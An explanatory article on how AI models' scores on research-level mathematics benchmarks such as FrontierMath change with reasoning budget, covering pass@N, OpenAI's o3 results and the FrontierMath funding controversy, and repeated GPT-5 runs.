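# How scores on research-level mathematics benchmarks change as AI models get larger reasoning budgets

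## Research-style benchmarks and the ways of spending more computing on them

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems, marked in a fixed way, on which people compare AI models. A single percentage used to describe the result well enough, but it describes less now that developers sell models that reason at length before they answer. The percentage depends on the model's reasoning budget, which is how much computing it may use on each problem. Testers measure this budget in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes), dollars, hours or attempts. Jason Rute concluded in December 2024 that "we should look at the plot, not a single number." He was writing in Eric's *FrontierMath, a benchmark for evaluating advanced mathema...* (2024), a chat thread among users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

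The plot shows score against reasoning budget. Its shape matters here, particularly whether the curve for research mathematics flattens at a smaller budget than the curve for school olympiad problems.

### Olympiad problems and research problems

In *FrontierMath* (2024), a blog post under the name vEnhance, the olympiad coordinator Evan Chen lists what setters look for in a problem for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It should need a new idea, but carrying out that idea should be short, because contestants have only pencil and paper. It should also be elementary enough for a good student to understand the statement and finish the solution without specialist theory. Research problems also need new ideas, but they don't have to be elementary or have short solutions. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who are building a system at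 Google DeepMind, similarly write that an IMO solution usually runs to a few pages and uses standard theorems, while a research paper can take dozens of pages and draw on a vast literature. They add that models' knowledge of this literature is superficial because little training text covers any one advanced subject.

It isn't obvious whether this makes a larger budget more or less useful. Long arguments take many tokens, so a model that runs out of tokens should gain a lot from having more. But more reasoning can't supply a theorem that the model never learned, and a longer argument has more steps that could be wrong.

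"Research-style" also covers three rather different kinds of problem, depending on how anyone can tell that a solution is right.

Final-answer problems ask for a number or a formula, which a program compares with a stored answer without reading the argument. Examples include FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, and Benchmarks in Leipzig, a set of 100 questions from 49 mathematicians that *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists as a related benchmark. Marking takes very little work, so a tester can do the many runs needed to plot scores against reasoning budget. However, a right number may rest on a bad argument. An IMO silver medallist who has helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers writes in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that it was surprisingly hard to make creative problems in that format, and suspects that many of FrontierMath's problems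 require less insight than a proof would.

Unpublished proof problems require a model to write out the argument. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger works. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, and had kept the proofs off the internet. A human expert has to read every submission to this kind of benchmark, so there are few problems and few attempts at each.

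Open problems have no known solution, so a model's answer can't be compared with a stored one. Epoch AI has tried two ways around this. In one set, described in its *About FrontierMath*, each problem asks for a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as an integer solution of an equation, and comes with a program that checks it. Most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement, as the paper *FrontierMath Erdős* points out. For 68 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore requires the model to write a proof or disproof in Lean within a fixed budget. An open problem may also have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI's rough guess is that this is true of at least 10% of the problems in the set with checkable objects, and it hopes the share is less than 40%, in which case no budget would bring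 a model to 100% on that set.

### FrontierMath

Most measurements of how scores on research-style mathematics change with budget use FrontierMath or one of its offshoots. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, writers of IMO questions and Fields medallists. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and other mathematicians reviewed it for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of the problem set.

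The main set has three tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* puts about 20% of the problems in Tier 1 (undergraduate level), 40% in Tier 2 (graduate level) and 40% in Tier 3 (research level). These labels are approximate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest Tier 3 problems as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and reserves the term "research-level" for Tier 4, an extra set of 50 problems from professional mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, these can take experts weeks. Rute relayed in Eric's thread a remark by Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, that the lowest tier was at about the level of the IMO. A score on Tiers 1 to 3 therefore mixes problems of olympiad difficulty with much harder ones, so comparing "olympiad" with "FrontierMath" scores does not cleanly separate the two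 levels of difficulty.

Epoch AI has published ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4. In the original version (v1), this left 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI computes nearly all the scores it reports on the private problems. A correction on 12 June 2026 repaired many faulty problems and removed twelve. The corrected version (v2) has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, counting both public and private ones. Scores on v1 and v2 are not directly comparable.

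One of the public problems gives the flavour. Kim Morrison restated it in Lean in Eric's thread: how many points does the curve x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 have in the projective plane over the field with 5¹⁸ elements? (A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, here about 3.8 trillion.) Nobody can try all the candidates. But a theorem of André Weil says that the count over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

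5ⁿ + 1 − (a₁ⁿ + a₂ⁿ + … + a₆ⁿ)

for six fixed complex numbers a₁ to a₆, and for this curve the counts over the three smallest fields are enough to determine them. A short program finds 6, 26 and 126 points over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements, each time one more than the size of the field. It is tempting to guess that the pattern goes on, and the guess is wrong. The six numbers turn out to be the solutions of a⁶ = −125. Each of them has an eighteenth power of −5⁹, so the answer is 5¹⁸ + 1 + 6·5⁹ = 3,814,708,984,376. The solver needs a piece of theory and a small computation, and never has to write out a proof.

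A model submits its answer as a Python function that takes no input and returns the number or expression within 30 seconds. It can run Python while it works, in calls of up to 30 seconds each. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

Reviewers at FrontierMath's launch required less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics. That limit is strict enough for a single attempt but would not be for repeated ones, since an independent 1% chance on each of 32 attempts gives a 27% chance of at least one correct guess. Most answers are much harder to guess than the rule requires, because they are large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts the score from random guessing at about zero. Guesses based on a pattern or a half-proved formula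 are harder to rule out. One contributor of problems, commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, thought that problems vary a great deal in how well they prevent such guesses.

The standard test also caps the number of tokens a model can use on each problem, and the cap has risen a hundredfold. At launch it was about 10,000 tokens. In Eric's thread, Auguste Poiroux immediately objected that OpenAI advised customers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for its reasoning models, and that Claude, Grok and GPT-4o had hit the cap in more than 45% of their answers. The cap therefore partly explains the well-known first result, that no model solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI later raised the cap to 100,000 tokens, then to 1,000,000 on 13 November 2025 because models were exceeding it more and more often, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1,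 old)*. Since then, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* keeps the same rule. The limit covers both the tokens a model reads and those it writes.

Epoch AI tested GPT-5 at medium effort on Tiers 1 to 3 and measured 25% with the tighter cap of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a cap of 1 million. The model had exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems, so answers cut off by the cap can explain at most three of the four percentage points. The rest is probably chance variation between the two runs, or else the model worked differently because the prompt stated a larger budget.

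### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more computing is to let one model think longer. Developers provide an effort setting for this. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and the available ones depend on the model. The setting guides how much the model thinks but doesn't fix the number of tokens, so two problems run at the same setting can cost very different amounts. The user gets one answer and doesn't have to choose among several. A tester can also lengthen an attempt by raising the token limit or telling the model to continue. *h1* (2026) does this for formal proofs with a simple loop, in which the model keeps revising its proof or changes its approach until the money runs out.

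A high-compute mode, such as GPT-5 Pro, Grok 4 Heavy or Gemini Deep Think, is a separate product that uses far more computing on each answer. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributes Deep Think's results to parallel reasoning, which explores several hypotheses at the same time. The user sees only one question and one answer, because any weighing of rival attempts happens inside the product. Outsiders usually can't vary the amount of computing, so they get a single score rather than a curve. That score may also not be directly comparable with others. In October 2025 Epoch AI had to type its Tier 4 problems into the companies' web apps by hand, and the models there had web search, which Epoch's standard test doesn't provide.

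If a model solves a given problem with probability p on one try, the chance that at least one of N independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Pass@N is the average of this chance over all the problems in a set. Pass@1 is single-run accuracy, the ordinary benchmark score. A problem with p = 0.5 is almost certain to be solved within eight tries. One with p = 0.02 has a 15% chance in eight tries and 48% in 32, and one with p = 0 is never solved. Early attempts therefore solve mostly easy problems, and later gains come from problems the model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. A related but looser measure, the ever-solved count, is the number of problems that any model has solved in any recorded run.

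Pass@N can overstate how many problems a user could solve with N attempts. The benchmark's grader knows the right answer and can find it among 32 candidates, if there is one, but a user with a new problem has to choose among them without knowing the answer. In 2025, Epoch AI reported two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. Each solved six of the 48 problems, and together they solved eight. Both runs therefore solved the same four problems, and only one run was right on each of four others. Somebody without the answer key would have had to pick the right answer on all four of those to reach eight.

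*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives the general rule that the success rate after selection can never exceed pass@N, and equals it only if the selector always recognises a correct answer. Taking the most common answer requires little computing, but it discards a correct answer that appears once if a wrong answer appears more often. People can also do the selecting. For some of the First Proof questions, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment, which is a different achievement from solving the problem in one unaided attempt. Where Lean checks the proof, as it does for the Erdős problems, the selector is close to perfect, so the success rate after selection is close to pass@N, provided that somebody has stated the problem correctly in Lean.

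The remaining option is to put the checking into a harness, the software around a model. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for code that calls publicly available models. In a looser sense, every test has a harness, if only to pass the problem to the model and run its Python code. In Aletheia, built by Feng and colleagues, a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser repairs them. These steps repeat until the verifier approves the solution or the attempts run out. All three parts call the same model, because the designers had noticed that a model can often find flaws in a separate step that it missed while writing. For the extra money, a user gets an answer that the verifier has approved, or sometimes a report that the system found none, which for a long proof may be more useful than another confident attempt. The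 spending is hard to plot, though, because the number of cycles varies from problem to problem and nobody can set the total exactly in advance.

These categories overlap, since a high-compute mode may well run repeated attempts and checks internally. In the *h1* experiments, the simple loop often matched or beat specialised workflows that used the same model at comparable cost. On open research problems, extending one attempt could be more efficient than starting several.

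### What "saturates earlier" can mean

A plateau is the part of a curve where further spending adds almost nothing. It has a height, which is the score reached, and an onset, which is the budget at which it begins. Somebody who says that research problems saturate earlier than olympiad problems may mean that the plateau is lower, that it begins at a smaller budget, or that each doubling of the budget adds fewer points on the way up. People slide between these, and they are separate claims. Here are two invented curves, with scores in per cent:

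| Budget per problem | $1 | $2 | $4 | $8 | $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad set | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Research set | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The research curve's plateau is half as high as the other curve's. Both curves gain ten points per doubling until they flatten at $8, so only the claim about height is true. If the research scores had been 60, 70, 80, 80 and 80, the plateau would have begun earlier, at $4, with the same height and the same gain per doubling. If they had been 65, 70, 75, 80 and 80, the only difference would have been a smaller gain per doubling.

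The practical advice also differs. A low plateau is a reason to wait for a better model, and a plateau that begins at a smaller budget is a reason to stop adding computing sooner. When each doubling of the budget brings only a small gain, scores can still improve, but further progress takes a lot of computing.

Gains per doubling of compute are harder to compare when scores are near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's failures, while going from 20% to 25% removes a sixteenth of them, yet both are gains of five points. A model that scores close to 100% on an olympiad benchmark can gain little because few problems are left to solve. It is fairer to compare olympiad and research benchmarks over ranges where their scores are similar, but published results do not always allow this.

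Scores can also level off for several reasons. The model may be unable to solve more problems, at least at the budgets tried so far. The protocol may have limited the model, as the 10,000-token cap did in 2024. Or the benchmark may contain errors. If 10% of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 90%.

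## OpenAI's high-compute scores for o3 and o3-mini, 2024 to 2025

When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, extra computing seemed to raise scores on it very little. Epoch AI's staff saw gains of only a few percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved about 2% of the problems in one attempt and about 6% in eight, a gain of a little over one point for each of the three doublings in budget. It must have solved mostly the same few problems each time, since a 2% chance on every problem would have given about 15% in eight attempts.

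On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against a previous best of 2.0%, as The Decoder reported. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said on the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a large reasoning budget. OpenAI did not disclose the settings, so outsiders didn't know how many tokens o3 had used, how many answers it had produced for each problem, or what they cost. The announcement also gave a second score for o3, of 10% or less, and Elliot Glazer later said that Epoch AI didn't know what accounted for the difference.

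A larger budget alone would probably not have taken o1-preview to 25%. At four points per tenfold increase, it would have needed about half a million times as much compute. So o3 was almost certainly a better model. But its lower score suggests that it did not reach 25% when run with less compute.

On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released scores for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. At high effort and with a Python tool, it solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of those in Tier 3, according to OpenAI (2025), which called these numbers provisional. Without tools, it solved 9% on the first attempt. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that this rose to 20% with eight attempts. The gain was nearly four percentage points per doubling of attempts, about three times what o1-preview gained from the same number of extra attempts.

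Epoch AI then tested the publicly available models and measured 11% for o3-mini at high effort. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that it scored about 10% on Epoch AI's test, behind o4-mini (15% to 19%) and slightly behind o3-mini. With 290 problems, chance alone moves a score of this size by about two points either way, so the small gap between o3 and o3-mini is weak evidence that either is better.

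| Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 preview | OpenAI | undisclosed | 25.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | no tools, one attempt | 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | eight attempts | 20% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python tool, first attempt | over 32% |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | standard test, with Python | 11% |
| o3, April 2025 release | Epoch AI | standard test, with Python | about 10% |

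These scores are all from v1, and Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of its problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% on Epoch AI's own test by September 2025, when GPT-5 scored 24.83%.

### What could explain the gap

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could only guess why the scores differed. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more compute per problem, or a different set of problems (the 180 in the benchmark as of November 2024 rather than the 290 private ones as of February 2025). Glazer also listed tool use and majority voting as possible reasons.

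Arithmetic rules out the choice of problems as the main cause. Epoch AI's 11% for o3-mini means about 32 correct answers out of 290. Suppose that all 32 were among OpenAI's 180 problems. Suppose also that those 180 included the ten problems that Epoch AI later made public, and that o3-mini solved every one of them. It would then have solved 42 out of 180, or 23%, which is still far below 32%. The same generous assumptions bring the released o3 to about 22%, against 25.2%. The calculation does assume that the later set kept all 180 problems. A realistic difference between the sets is probably worth a few points at most. (Oddly, no single run on 180 problems can give 25.2%, since 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or used a slightly different set.)

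OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 9% without tools and 32% with Python. Epoch AI's test also provides Python, but o3-mini scored only 11% there. Either OpenAI's Python tool was much less restrictive than Epoch AI's, which keeps no variables between calls, or something else changed between OpenAI's two tests.

A better harness could have been part of that. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave two scores for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software: 39% with the open-source harness Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. The 22-point gap is about as large as the one on FrontierMath. But a harness may well matter more for fixing software than for solving a mathematics problem, because fixing software depends heavily on finding the right files and running tests.

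There is less evidence for voting. OpenAI did use it elsewhere, and its chart for AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, shows the result of a majority vote over 64 samples. But OpenAI described the 32% on FrontierMath as a first-attempt score, which would be a strange way to describe a vote. A vote over the eight attempts that gave 20% also couldn't have produced 32%, because choosing among N answers can't score higher than pass@N. Voting over many more answers, or over answers reached with Python, could have. OpenAI didn't call o3's 25.2% a first-attempt score, so voting remains a possible explanation for that result.

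The most direct evidence about longer thinking comes from Glazer, who had the reasoning traces (the written record of the model's thinking) from the high-scoring o3-mini run. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer described the traces as extremely long and like a dialogue the model held with itself. According to Glazer, the model was fairly good at catching its own errors and fabrications, and it backtracked until it found a path to an answer it was confident in. Glazer was also fairly sure that no member of the public could get this level of performance from the model.

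This surprised the post's author, who had tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat interface on Hungarian school competition problems. The model had seemed to go in circles, and beyond some point more time did not help it produce a good proof. After reading Glazer's comment, the author added a note accepting that the model could use longer thinking better than expected. Glazer's account is good evidence that the extra tokens helped. But Glazer doesn't say how many of the correct answers depended on a late correction, and a trace made inside OpenAI's harness doesn't distinguish the effect of the harness from that of the tokens.

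The scores by tier also bear on whether research problems benefit less from a larger budget. Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, but in OpenAI's run the model did almost as well on Tier 3 (28%) as on the whole set (32%). If Tier 3 made up about 40% of OpenAI's problems, as it does of the main set, the model scored about 35% on the easier tiers. So whatever OpenAI added may have helped with the hard problems at least as much as with the easy ones, while one would expect the opposite if larger budgets stopped helping sooner on research mathematics. The comparison is loose because the effort settings differed and the problems probably did too. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* instead interprets the nearly equal scores as a sign that a similar share of each tier turned out to need few ideas.

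A further cause for o3 is that the model itself changed. ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract puzzles, examined both versions. According to its report *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was tuned for chat and other products and was a different model from the December preview, and that users could not get the preview's level of test-time compute. On the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, the preview scored 76% at low compute and 88% at high compute. The released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles, too few for a usable score.

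These puzzle scores show that the two versions performed very differently, but not how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the model and how much from the computing budget. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the first ARC-AGI dataset and had not trained the released model on it directly, so part of the drop may come from that difference in training rather than from general ability or computing. The FrontierMath scores for o3-mini may also come from different versions. One contributor of problems concluded from Glazer's comment that OpenAI had probably reported its best internal version, while Epoch AI tested the public one.

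### Why the scores do not give a slope

To find how many points each doubling of the budget adds, one divides the difference between two scores by the number of doublings between their budgets:

gain per doubling = (s₂ − s₁) / log₂(B₂ / B₁)

The gain per doubling is the increase in score divided by the number of times the reasoning budget doubled. o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's test and 32% in OpenAI's, a difference of 21 points, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much larger OpenAI's budget was. If it was eight times as large per problem, the gain was seven points per doubling, and extra reasoning would be very effective. If it was a thousand times as large, the gain was about two points per doubling, not much better than o1-preview's gain from repeated attempts.

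Knowing the budgets would help only partly, because the 21-point gain also includes whatever the harness contributed, and a slope should describe one system as its budget grows. Two scores are also too few to determine the shape of the curve. The score could have risen steadily to 32%, or reached 32% at a tenth of the final budget and stayed there. Distinguishing these cases, and so identifying a plateau, would require scores at intermediate budgets.

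The lower scores of 9% in one attempt and 20% in eight are more useful for measuring the effect of a larger reasoning budget, because they come from the same model and the ratio of the budgets is known. But the 20% is a pass@8 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of the eight attempts is correct, so a user who had to choose one of the eight answers would probably score lower.

The hidden budgets also confused comparisons with olympiad mathematics. When OpenAI announced o3's 25% score, Glazer expected the model to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. Yet *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports no known case of o3-mini solving a recent IMO problem, although o3-mini had scored higher than o3 on FrontierMath. It attributes this mainly to the difference between problems with numerical answers and problems that require proofs. That may be right, but the budget differed as well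 as the kind of problem. The FrontierMath score came from OpenAI's private settings, while the impression that o3-mini was weak on IMO problems came from a chat window with at most a few tries per problem.

### OpenAI's funding and access

Outsiders had another reason to be wary of the 25.2%. On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch AI added a line to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. To prevent leaks, they had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided even emailing about the problems, and many people had assumed that no AI company would see the answers. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", and *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning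 in language models, describes the o3 result as somewhat controversial because of it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions of all but 50, the held-out set, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract had also barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI before the o3 launch, but not from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them this systematically.

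The simplest worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the LessWrong post that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against this. Commenters told Besiroglu to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers often don't notice what is in their training data.

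Other commenters worried that OpenAI could test successive versions of a model on FrontierMath and keep whichever scored best, without training on any of the problems. Other companies couldn't do this because they didn't have the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI publicly denied it, writing that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The timing offers some support for his denial in the case of o3, because work on the problems had begun only around September 2024.

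The held-out set meant to settle the matter wasn't ready. Besiroglu's reply referred to it as already existing, but Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems new to the model. In March 2025 a contributor commenting on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* could find no published results from the held-out set. The contributor also noted that the 290 "private" problems behind Epoch AI's scores were a different set. Those problems were hidden from the public, but OpenAI had the solutions to most of them.

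That last fact makes it less likely that memorised answers explain the gap. A model doesn't need much reasoning to repeat a memorised answer, and o3-mini scored only 11% in Epoch AI's test, on problems whose solutions OpenAI mostly held. If the model had learned many of those answers in training, it should have scored higher. This argument is weaker if OpenAI's 32% came from a different internal version. It also doesn't rule out that OpenAI tuned its harness on FrontierMath problems, which would produce a high score in OpenAI's own tests and a low one elsewhere.

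## Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3

OpenAI's scores for o3 and o3-mini can't be used to calculate how much scores rise with budget, because OpenAI didn't publish the budgets. Repeating the same run avoids this problem, since N runs use about N times as much compute as one. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran GPT-5 (not the high-compute GPT-5 Pro) 32 times on the 290 private problems in the original version of Tiers 1 to 3.

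Burnham had meant to use high effort, but a bug in the testing software set it to medium. Each attempt could use up to 1 million tokens, ten times the usual limit then. When Burnham first tried the larger limit, GPT-5 never exceeded it, so the limit probably had little effect on the results.

Burnham also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can search the web. OpenAI carried out those runs and Epoch AI graded the answers. The gains below are in percentage points.

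| Attempts per problem (N) | GPT-5, pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

Each doubling of attempts raised GPT-5's score by about one percentage point less than the doubling before. GPT-5 solved about 16 new problems when it went from one attempt to two, but only about four when it went from 16 to 32, which took 4,640 further attempts (16 on each of 290 problems). Burnham extended this decline, which gives another half a point at 64 attempts and nothing after that. Allowing for gains to continue somewhat longer, he guessed that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. If every doubling had added 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have reached 56% after 32 attempts and 100% after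 roughly 9,000.

### Where the shape of the curve comes from

Pass@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over all the problems, where p is the chance of solving a given problem on one attempt. The formula assumes that p is the same on every attempt, which is reasonable. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports on a model that was given the same problems in five separate sessions. Its success rate on each problem varied hardly more between sessions than chance would produce.

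The formula also shows which problems add most to the gain from each doubling of attempts. If q is the chance that the model has failed on all of its first N attempts at a problem, then doubling to 2N adds q − q² to that problem's expected score. This is largest when q is one half, which means problems with p near 0.5 for the step from one attempt to two, and near 0.04 for the step from 16 to 32. By that later step, the model has already solved much easier problems and still fails on much harder ones. So the gain from each doubling is a rough count of the problems in one band of difficulty, and shrinking gains mean that the harder bands contain fewer problems.

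An invented set of 100 problems shows how this works. Let a model always solve 20 of them, solve 16 half the time, solve 11 one time in ten, and never solve the other 53. These are the expected numbers of problems solved:

| N | 20 problems, p = 1 | 16 problems, p = 0.5 | 11 problems, p = 0.1 | 53 problems, p = 0 | Total | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 8.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 29.1 | 29% |
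| 2 | 20 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 34.1 | 35% |
| 4 | 20 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 38.8 | 39% |
| 8 | 20 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 0 | 42.2 | 43% |
| 16 | 20 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 45.0 | 45% |
| 32 | 20 | 16.0 | 10.6 | 0 | 46.6 | 46% |

The totals stay within about a point of GPT-5's scores. Nearly all the coin-flip problems are solved within four attempts, and almost all later gains come from the 11 harder ones. Attempts beyond the 32nd would add only 0.4 of a problem on average, because the other 53 unsolved problems are impossible. Other mixtures would fit the data about as well, so the four groups are an illustration rather than a measurement of FrontierMath.

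ChatGPT Agent's curve starts below GPT-5's and is above it from four attempts onwards, so which system scores higher depends on the number of attempts. A toy example in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) shows how this can happen. Three problems with success chances of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 give a pass@1 of 53%, while three with chances of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 give only 13%. Yet the second set is ahead between about 20 and 2,000 attempts, because none of its problems is as hard as the first set's hardest. ChatGPT Agent probably had more problems than GPT-5 that it solved only occasionally. Web search may be part of the reason, if only some attempts found a useful paper.

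### Another attempt, higher effort or more tokens

With the old cap of 100,000 tokens, raising GPT-5's effort from medium to high increased its score from 25% to 27%. Raising the cap tenfold at medium effort added four points. Both gains are smaller than the 5.4 points gained from a second attempt.

They are also not much larger than chance variation. On the invented set, enlarged to 290 problems, the score of a single run would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two identical runs one of nearly 2 points. The gain from higher effort is therefore about what one might see from running the same model twice. The gain from the higher cap is about twice that, so it is less likely to be pure luck. (Epoch AI gives a larger margin, about 3 points, for another model's score on these 290 problems. A margin of that size also allows for a different selection of problems,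 which matters less when both runs use the same ones.)

The comparison overstates the value of a second attempt, though, because a user without the answer key gains nothing by picking at random between two different answers. With more attempts, the user can choose the most common answer, but voting soon stops helping. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 128 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The paper also tested three methods of selecting a final answer, which used majority votes and a model that scores solutions. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of them was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

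### Why earlier curves rose more steadily

Burnham ran the experiment partly because earlier work had found that pass@N grows in proportion to log N, so that every doubling of N brings the same gain. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported roughly this pattern for programming contests, and warned that the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical. Brown and colleagues found it on several tasks. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points per doubling over eight doublings. GPT-5 gained slightly more than that from its first doubling on FrontierMath, but less than a third as much from its fifth.

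Each doubling of attempts adds the same number of points only if each band of difficulty contains the same number of problems. Suppose p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and a set has ten problems with p = 1/2, ten with p = 1/4, ten with p = 1/8, and so on down to ten with p = 1/1,024. The expected scores for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts are 10, 17, 25, 34, 44 and 53%. After the first few doublings, each one adds nearly ten points, because it gives each group of ten about the same chance of being solved as the next easier group had before. If p varies continuously, the number of problems near a given p must be proportional to 1/p.

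This growth can't continue forever, because no score exceeds 100%. In the example, it slows once N approaches 1,000 and the groups run out. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1/p spread with a smallest allowed value of p, and showed that the remaining failures disappear exponentially fast when N is very large. The straight line is only the middle of the curve. Brown and colleagues likewise describe their curves as S-shaped when N is on a logarithmic scale.

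For large N, Schaeffer and colleagues explain a different regularity, a power law. On any single problem the chance of total failure falls exponentially with N, but the average over a benchmark can fall much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny p hold it up. If the density of problems near p = 0 is close to C·pᵇ⁻¹, for constants C and b greater than zero, then

1 − pass@N ≈ C·Γ(b)·N⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law by replacing p with z/N in the average. Under it, every doubling removes the same fraction of the problems still unsolved.

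GPT-5's scores don't follow this rule. The number of unsolved problems fell from 205 to 189, 176, 167, 160 and 156, so successive doublings removed about 8%, 7%, 5%, 4% and 2.5% of the remaining problems. A large group of problems with p at or very near zero would produce this pattern. ChatGPT Agent comes closer to a power law. Its four doublings removed about 9%, 9%, 8% and 8%, which is a much weaker sign of an approaching ceiling.

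Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, allows for a ceiling by multiplying the curve by a factor A, the highest pass@N the model can reach. On Burnham's extrapolation, A would be about 0.47 for GPT-5. Brown and colleagues found two different reasons why models fail on problems despite repeated attempts. Their Pythia models, which they suspect had seen little code in training, solved no programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 grade-school problems, and the reference answer to that one was wrong. Wrong answers may also account for part of GPT-5's ceiling, since Epoch AI later corrected many FrontierMath problems.

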